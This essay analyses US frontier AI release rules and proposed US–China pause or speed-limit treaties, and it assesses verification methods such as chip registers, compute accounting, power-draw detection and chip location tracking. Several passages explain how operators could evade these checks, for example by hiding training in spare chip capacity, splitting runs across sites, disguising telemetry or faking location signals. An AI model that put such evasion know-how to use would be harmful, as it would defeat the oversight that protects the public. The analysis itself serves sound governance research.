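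Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether safety or favouritism motivated a decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order arbitrary and argued that nobody could tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Choosing trusted partners raises the same problem. Early access to the best model is worth money, and hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that this alone could turn a voluntary scheme into a compulsory one. Conner imagines an administration giving its own party's committee early access before an election and denying it to the other party's. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but if the framework is unpublished, the public might not find out.

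Critics on the left and right share this fear but draw different conclusions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes approval before release because it thinks any choke point will become a political tool for whoever governs next. It prefers the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered the Commerce Department since 2024. Conner thinks the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power subject to court review. The Atlantic Council's article proposes a specific version, in which the government would have to send Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The June order would have ended within that period anyway, but officials would have had to justify it in writing.

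Leading firms may also shape the rules to suit themselves. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is right, Fable 5 would have stayed online under this test. But these thresholds are much lower than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the draft is not obviously lax.

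The FRONTIER Act would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending, which should spare small competitors. But the blogger Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that the bill would permanently override state laws and leave enforcement to a single Commerce official. Nobody else could enforce the law if that official had no interest in doing so.

### When a rival releases first

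Even a fair rule is harder to maintain when a foreign competitor ignores it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could help Chinese firms win foreign markets. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Fable 5 was offline. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit that America would harm its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" overnight.

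No public evidence shows that Chinese releases caused Washington to lift the June order, and the letter that ended it cited Anthropic's promises on security. But pressure from rival releases is easy to predict, and officials can yield to it without formally waiving anything, by testing for five days instead of thirty.

The effect of a delay also depends on which stage the rule covers. Delaying public release shortens the American lead only a little, because Chinese developers who learn from American models are delayed too. Delaying internal use slows American research with each new model. On the figures above, a wait of 60 to 90 days loses six to nine weeks of research a year if each model speeds up research by 20 per cent, and four to six months a year if each model doubles its speed. A country whose AI was improving that quickly might still pull away from China, but its developers would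 know how much further ahead they could have been. They could also break a rule on internal use with less risk of being noticed than a rule on release, since no customer would see the model arrive early.

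## What would a US–China halt or speed limit contain?

American rules on release or internal use do not bind Chinese developers, so several proposals would put both countries under the same limits. The most ambitious is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published it in November 2025. The AI Futures Project proposed a shorter pause in *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and Amodei's September essay set out a ladder of possible deals with China.

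| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Amodei's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely | Build safeguards while the economy puts existing AI to use | Slow AI's improvement of itself and keep the democracies ahead |
| Limits | Caps on training, monitoring of chips, a ban on some research | A pause in frontier research | Four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause |
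| Parties | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | The United States and China, with checks on other countries | The United States and other democracies, with China |
| Duration | Possibly decades | A couple of years | No fixed term |

### MIRI's halt

The draft would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A 90-day run on 100,000 modern chips uses about 300 times as much and would reach the cap in about seven hours. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to inspectors, use only approved training methods, and get written consent from one American and one Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

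Scher and colleagues chose a cap slightly below the size of near-frontier training runs in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the cap by mid-2025, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The draft would leave those models in use but limit any further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

A separate rule for chips would give each country 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) and place it in a site open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and continue running permitted models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The limit of 16 matches the training caps, because a developer with 16 H100s needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

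The design assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model can cause a catastrophe in use, or can do much of AI research, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive checks. Since then, OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for hacking, and METR has credited AI with much of Anthropic's faster progress. A treaty signed today would probably need the controls on use that the draft tries to avoid.

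### Why the draft restricts research too

A fixed cap on FLOP allows more capable models as training methods improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year on past trends. The table shows what would happen to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today if both countries capped training but let research on methods continue.

| Years of further research | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
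|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could train the forbidden model without reaching the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold. Governments could lower the limits, but the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. If AI sped up research so that the compute needed fell ninefold a year, these changes would take half as long.

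Progress in algorithms can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could come without warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip limits would hardly affect it.

The research ban would cover a large part of academic machine learning, because the draft's definition of frontier methods includes model designs, training algorithms and ways of choosing data. Scher and colleagues want exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, and hope to leave other fields almost untouched.

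They think a ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. That assumption has weakened since 2025, because Claude can now run experiments well enough to let less skilled people do work that used to need an expert. A research ban would have to cover what people ask their AI agents to do.

### Plan A's short pause

Semafor reports that Plan A would pause frontier research for a couple of years so that the industry can build a framework for safe development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". Semafor's writer agrees that current models could support years of growth even if frontier development stopped now, provided countries build enough data centres to run them.

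This is a better answer than a plain halt to people who want full speed, though the pause would still delay discoveries that require a stronger model.

But the new data centres would also create a compute overhang. If the supply of chips triples each year, developers will have nine times as many after two years and can train much larger models as soon as the pause ends. A ninefold increase is about a normal year's growth in effective compute, so a two-year pause that ended all at once might delay the frontier by little more than one year. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit on training gradually, or they could build data centres more slowly and give up some of the growth.

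Semafor's writer compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. The comparison is fair to the plan's chances in 2026, but it applies at least as strongly to a halt that might last decades.

### Amodei's ladder

Amodei would start with deals that require little sacrifice from either side. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, followed by mandatory testing of powerful models for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would come next, and then a full pause. The first two steps would reduce particular dangers but would barely slow development, since they restrict neither training nor internal use.

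A speed limit would slow development directly, but only if both governments could agree on how to measure speed. Amodei's model is SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which in 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. The policy specialist Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Sinha adds that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

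Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs such as compute. His clearest proposal for a speed limit is an American law imposing a wait of 60 to 90 days on internal use. A treaty could easily specify the number of days, but the wait would be hard to enforce inside one company and harder still between rival governments.

Advocates of a halt think that a working speed limit would still be too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. After Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. The comparison is convincing if nobody can tell how close the danger is, but weaker if researchers can get better at predicting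 danger by studying each new model, as Amodei believes.

Amodei thinks a global pause, the top step of his ladder, is unlikely, mainly because it would be so hard to verify. He doesn't currently want one either. In November he called a pause "undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely.

Anthropic's CEO wants a larger American lead before the harder negotiations begin. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. The Indian Express reports that he expects a wider lead over the next three to five years to make limits easier to negotiate.

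MIRI's figures are a strong argument against waiting that long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall 27-fold in three years and 243-fold in five, and inspectors will have far smaller clusters to find. A larger lead may not make Beijing more willing to pause either. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard joins a pause only if its fear of catastrophe is high enough, and doubling the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 raises that threshold from about 3.6 to 4.1. Sinha makes the same criticism, noting that in this model greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard from racing, but a shortage of chips does not. Amodei could reply that a larger lead lets the United States slow down without China's consent, which is valuable if China would refuse anyway.

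The three plans could still begin the same way. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Washington and Beijing could agree to share test results, for example, before deciding whether to aim for a halt.

### When would a halt end, and who would decide?

In March 2026 Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, asked people who want a pause what exactly the United States and China would have to achieve before it ended, who would decide whether they had achieved it, and what would happen if the two governments disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces his questions.

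MIRI gives the fullest account of the conditions for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could do so once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build advanced AI carefully. Governments could add further conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. None of these conditions has a numerical test, and Scher and colleagues say the details are open to debate.

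It would be hard to tell whether the condition on alignment had been met. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in AI more capable than today's, which the treaty would forbid anyone to train. Researchers could build an excellent record on permitted models and still not know whether their methods would work on stronger ones. The monitored project might solve this by advancing in small steps, but governments would then have to decide when the first step was safe enough, without the evidence that only later steps could provide.

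The draft gives the decision to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto proposals from the treaty's technical staff. The answer to Ball's third question is therefore that the limits stay in place if the two governments disagree. This protects the more cautious government, but it also lets a government that benefits from the halt prolong it by insisting that the safety conditions are unmet. Beijing might do so while Chinese factories learned to make better chips, for example, and Washington would struggle to prove that the safety concern was insincere. Each new council member would add another veto. A frustrated government could leave the treaty, but MIRI's draft would require it to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters first.

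The same voting rule would make the treaty hard to tighten. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could lower the FLOP cap at once, but only for 30 days unless the council agreed to keep the change. If the council deadlocked, the old cap would stand, and any secret research would make it looser in practice.

Semafor's description of Plan A mentions a duration but no safety condition and no body to decide whether the two sides have met one. A fixed-term pause would avoid Ball's questions about judging success, but research would resume whether or not the safeguards were ready. Each government would also know the restart date and could spend the pause preparing for it.

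Amodei's speed limit would let development continue, so it doesn't need a condition for restarting it. The United States and China would have to agree on whether either had exceeded the limit. Within the United States, Amodei would rely on embedded evaluators to judge this. Neither The Indian Express nor Sinha describes a body that could settle the question between the two countries.

### Money and researchers that move abroad

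Ball also asked whether a pause would require controls to stop Americans from investing in chip factories, data centres and AI laboratories in other countries. He asked whether the government would have to revoke researchers' passports, and how a democracy should feel about adopting measures common in autocracies.

In a post on countries that stay out of the treaty, MIRI proposes that members make it illegal for their people and companies to fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise support banned research anywhere in the world. This rule is narrower than general capital controls, because an American could still buy shares in a foreign bank or car maker. Investors would have little reason to put money into a foreign AI data centre if the treaty prevented the data centre from buying chips.

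Researchers could keep their passports, but they would risk arrest for doing banned work abroad. Members would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to countries that defied the treaty. To make the restrictions easier to accept, governments would pay former AI developers to do safer research. Foreign laboratories would then have to offer them more money to recruit them.

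Democracies already restrict some technical work and publication. The American chip controls of 2022 limit the help American citizens may give advanced Chinese chip factories, and the United States limits publication of some nuclear research. But machine learning has far more practitioners than nuclear weapons design, and much of the work is shared openly as papers and code. A ban on publishing and teaching would affect many people who have no interest in superintelligence.

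Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They propose narrow powers, public reporting and control by several countries as safeguards. This defence depends on believing that someone could soon build superintelligence and control it, and people who doubt that would see only the loss of freedom.

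Semafor's account of Plan A includes no rule for investors or researchers who move abroad. A pause of a couple of years would give them less reason to leave than a halt that might last decades, although two years is long enough for a small team to do useful work on algorithms. Amodei's proposals deal mainly with hardware, including chip smuggling and access to overseas data centres. Researchers would have little reason to leave under his plan, because laboratories in the United States would keep training new models.

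### Countries outside the deal

Ball's last question was whether a pause would therefore need to include every country able to host large data centres. Scher and colleagues think it would. They estimate that if the United States and China paused together without enforcing limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Reaching today's frontier is not the same as building superintelligence, but both governments would lose their lead.

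Countries outside the treaty could weaken it long before they caught up with the US and China. Members would have to pay for monitoring these countries, and a member might secretly move its own research to one of them. Foreign companies free of the treaty's costs could also undercut companies that bear them, and those companies would then lobby their governments to leave the treaty or not to join it.

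MIRI wants joining the coalition to be more attractive than staying out. Members could use the coalition's data centres for permitted work, and richer governments would help poorer ones with the cost. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and chip-making machines and could be banned from selling AI services to members. If one of them moved towards superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

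MIRI compares this with the treatment of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered heavy sanctions. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, built them too. Scher and colleagues treat even one superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable to a large nuclear war, so a treaty about as successful as the nuclear one would fail by their standard.

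Their case is stronger on hardware. An outsider would depend on the same few chip firms as everyone else, and the high-bandwidth memory in their chips comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. Existing chips also wear out. An outsider with a hundredth of the compute needed for today's frontier models could reach that level in about four years if its training methods became three times as efficient each year. MIRI expects a country with few chips to need many years, and such a country would probably improve its methods more slowly than the world has with abundant compute. But it could start from the models that anyone can already download.

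Taiwan needs a special arrangement because Beijing does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues propose inspecting its chip factories under an arrangement like the one for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without a similar arrangement for chips, the coalition would not control the main source of new ones.

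Smaller AI powers would also have reasons to object. Sinha, who ranks India third among AI powers, notes that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would slow India too. Under MIRI's draft treaty, India's access to advanced chips would also depend on limits that Washington and Beijing could set without its vote. The council can add members, and a seat might persuade India to join, but it would also let India block any later decision to tighten the limits or end the halt.

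## Can each side check how the other uses its chips?

Suppose Washington and Beijing adopted MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and China then declared that a certain data centre had hosted no training run above the cap in the past 90 days. To test that claim, American inspectors would need to know where China's chips are, whether any have gone missing, and what the chips in that data centre computed.

If the data centre holds 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or 31 times the cap. They could reach the cap in less than three days. To rule out a breach, inspectors would therefore have to account for about 97 per cent of the chips' time. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.7 per cent.

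The table lists the main methods and how ready each was in late 2026.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Companies keep records, but there is no shared register | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellites and electricity records | Where large data centres are | In use now | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
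| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Possible at once, with consent | A count of chips does not reveal what they computed |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Small pilots | Blind to chips outside the monitored site |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared work took place | Small pilots | Misses work that the operator never declared |
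| Features built into chips | Where a chip is and what it has run | Location software in use; secure activity logs still to come | A state may be able to fake the reports |

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow. A shared register could track each new chip from the factory through packaging and shipping to an inspected site. China makes some of its own chips, so American inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Chinese output is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory.

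Inspectors would have to go on site to count the chips already in use. They could visit data centres, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to check that no chips left. MIRI's *Summary* of the same research compares this to the START nuclear treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases. The method needs no new technology, but each government would have to admit its rival's inspectors to some of its most valuable buildings.

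AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that, with inspectors on site, an unapproved training run would be as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control. The comparison works well for a data centre that is supposed to be switched off, but less well for one still serving customers, because the forbidden work runs on the same chips as the permitted work.

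### Checking what the chips computed

Operators could keep a log of every job their chips ran. They could then prove that enough of the log is accurate to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this second step compute accounting.

Inspectors could pick entries at random, run them again and compare the results, instead of repeating all the work. In the 10,000-chip data centre, a forbidden run would replace about 3.2 per cent of the declared work, so each sample has a 3.2 per cent chance of hitting a false entry. The chance of finding at least one false entry in n samples is 1 − 0.968ⁿ, which is 80 per cent for 50 samples and 96 per cent for 100. With 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 930 samples for a 95 per cent chance. American developers have far more chips than Chinese developers, so China's inspectors would have the harder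 job.

Sampling fails if the operator can rewrite the log after learning which entries the inspectors have chosen. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic in and out of a data centre and stores a timestamped hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes if the traffic does. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the stored hashes. The data would stay with the operator, but the device could not detect undeclared chips elsewhere.

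Re-running also needs a computer that both governments trust. China would not send its model weights to an American machine, and American inspectors would not accept a result from a Chinese one. The same program can give slightly different answers on different runs, so the comparison must allow small differences without letting either side use them to hide cheating.

Engineers have begun to test these ideas on a small scale. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a set of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes its findings even when a method fails. Amodo sells engineering services in this field, so its optimism needs independent support. Its one-rack pilot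 is also far smaller than a building with 10,000 chips.

An operator's log can be accurate but incomplete. Chips rarely run at full speed, so an operator could do everything it declared and use the spare capacity for something else. Re-running the declared work would not reveal the extra work. Power readings might, because every operation uses energy. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an operation needs varies widely. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out an amount of hidden work greater than the machine's entire capacity in its declared mode.

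If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under conditions they had observed, the upper bound on hidden work fell to about 6 per cent of capacity in the best case. For the 10,000-chip data centre, that is about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, enough for four forbidden runs. The tests used older A100 chips, and the bound is deliberately cautious, so a real cheat might hide less. Even so, this method probably cannot enforce a cap as low as MIRI's in a large data centre.

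### Telling training from ordinary use

Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing than how much. During training, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange updates and start again about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in step. Power use is less regular during inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, because requests arrive at random.

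Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control that measured a whole site's power use at least twice a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At 288 five-minute observations a day, a data centre doing no training would set off about three false alarms daily. Other equipment with a regular cycle could also trigger the meter, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a real site of the simulated size.

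Measurements at the chip are more precise. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained software to recognize the declared work on one chip and flag everything else, so inspectors would not have to predict how an operator might disguise training. The software caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them by responding only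 when many chips trigger alarms together, since a large training run needs many chips at once.

The method depends on the operator running only the declared work while inspectors record it. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the software could treat training as normal and raise no alarm later. Inspectors could test the software by running training themselves and checking that it raises an alarm, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of tampering.

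A more basic difficulty is that training increasingly consists of inference, the same computation as ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model answers huge numbers of practice questions, and answering them is inference even if the developer then uses the scores to train the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become too unreliable to base rules on. A power meter would also do little to help enforce a wait on internal use, because a finished model doing AI research is only running inference.

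### Spreading training over many sites

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each group of, say, 128 chips fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow to exchange training updates with other groups.

A group of chips that writes 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at four bytes each, sends 0.4 megabytes a second. At that rate, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, which is two terabytes at two bytes per weight, would take about two months. But developers can compress updates and exchange them less often. An update compressed to a thousandth of its size would take about 80 minutes to send.

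The same techniques could let several sites train one model together. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could complete a forbidden run in about three days if they lost no speed by working apart. In practice they would lose some, and estimates of how much differ. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that the losses will be small, so that their plan still works if training across sites proves easy. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban on large runs to push cheats towards training across several sites, and think that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

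Inspectors can still detect a training run split across several sites if they can recognise training at each one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tries to recognise it from readings that chips already provide, such as power use. These readings come from the operator's own equipment, and the operator can disguise training to defeat the software that interprets them. Kimpson cites one system that was 98 per cent accurate across nine types of chip but detected only 43 per cent of training under one disguise.

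### Chips that report on themselves

The chip itself would be the most informative source of evidence. It could keep a signed record of the programs it had run, and inspectors could check the record without seeing the model or its data. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but they were not designed to resist a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

Both governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips that would give the United States access, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia denies there are any. Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* disagreed widely about whether governments could rely on verification features in chips to check each other. The optimists thought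 getting these features into production would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists thought it was impossible.

One alternative is to attach a separate secure processor to each AI chip already in use. The processor would do much simpler work than the AI chip, so each side could examine its design more easily. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then install it.

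### Combining the methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper often called the "Six Layers" report, proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer would check declared work and search for undeclared work by its own means, so the others could still function if one failed. Any one of them, fully built, could verify compliance, and together they would reinforce each other.

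An American company might hide a flaw in the chips it sold to China, but the flaw would not affect a power meter that China had built. A power meter cannot show which model is running, but tapping the network and re-running samples of the work could help identify it. Neither device can find a secret data centre, but an employee there could report it.

If each of the six layers had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a breach, together they would catch 98 per cent of breaches. A secret data centre would have no taps or sensors, and its chips might be too old to have built-in reporting. That would leave the three layers that depend on people and spies, which would catch 87.5 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, because these layers are not fully independent. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

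Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also limit their plan to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A run on 3,000 chips for 90 days is about nine times MIRI's cap, so their methods suit a higher cap much better.

The Oxford proposal relies more on new equipment. Data centres would install special-purpose verification hardware, and the two governments would set up another data centre that both had inspected and trusted. Computers there could check one side's work without revealing it to the other, which would solve the problem of where to re-run samples. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect military devices such as AI-enabled weapons to remain an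 exception, because these move around and no government wants a rival to examine them.

### How many chips could a country hide?

Devices inside declared data centres are useless if a country keeps enough chips elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what governments would need to find with what they could see. The table uses the paper's estimates and counts chips in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one H100. The last column assumes that chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

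| Hidden chips | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts of power use and a very large cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts, with cooling towers too big for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt, with chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | A single 12-metre container | 9 to 10 months |

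Satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 chips or more. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also can't reliably identify small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips.

Those estimates apply to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government conceals a site, outsiders cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. They report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has traced only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

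Smuggling makes the chip count in China especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from about 280,000 H100-equivalents in criminal cases and press investigations, allows for undetected smuggling, and gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. In September, Epoch AI found another sign of smuggling in trade records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

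Beijing may know about the chips smuggled into China, and could declare them if it joined a treaty. But American inspectors would struggle to tell whether the declaration was complete. Epoch's 90 per cent range for the number of smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so a declaration of 300,000 and one of 1.5 million would both be plausible. The difference of 1.2 million chips is enough for twelve hidden clusters of 100,000.

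### American chip-location rules

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

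The chip industry had opposed the requirement as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's engineers had told him in private that it was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises their answer as "yeah, of course we can do this". On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require emerging cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

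The location-tracking software covers more than 100,000 chips and judges location partly from how long signals take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the round trip is at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds to answer.

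This test fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies a chip, because another computer near Singapore can then answer for the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticised an earlier draft of the act for not explaining what would happen if users faked these signals. Location checks also miss Chinese companies that rent chips in Southeast Asia, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes, because the chips are where they should be.

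The act would help a treaty by creating records of new exports, but it serves an American policy of denying chips to China. The act would give Beijing no information about chips in the United States, and Beijing would have little reason to trust tracking software that Nvidia controls.

### What Cold War negotiators could count

Arms-control negotiators often restricted the activities they could monitor rather than those that worried them most. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned only nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from afar. Both superpowers continued to test underground, which the treaty allowed because instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections could have helped, but Moscow offered at most three a year and Washington wanted at least seven.

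The 1972 SALT freeze covered missile launchers because satellite photographs showed silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States and the Soviet Union fitted more warheads to their missiles, and their arsenals grew while the freeze was in force.

Satellites can already find data centres above 10 megawatts, so governments could similarly limit their number and size by treaty without waiting for new instruments. But developers could still improve their training methods and spread work over smaller sites, much as the superpowers added warheads and tested underground.

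Better instruments later made stricter treaties possible. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of checking missiles with helping to produce the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Amodo wants AI researchers to imitate Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment. In that experiment, held in 1988, 25 years after the first test ban, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

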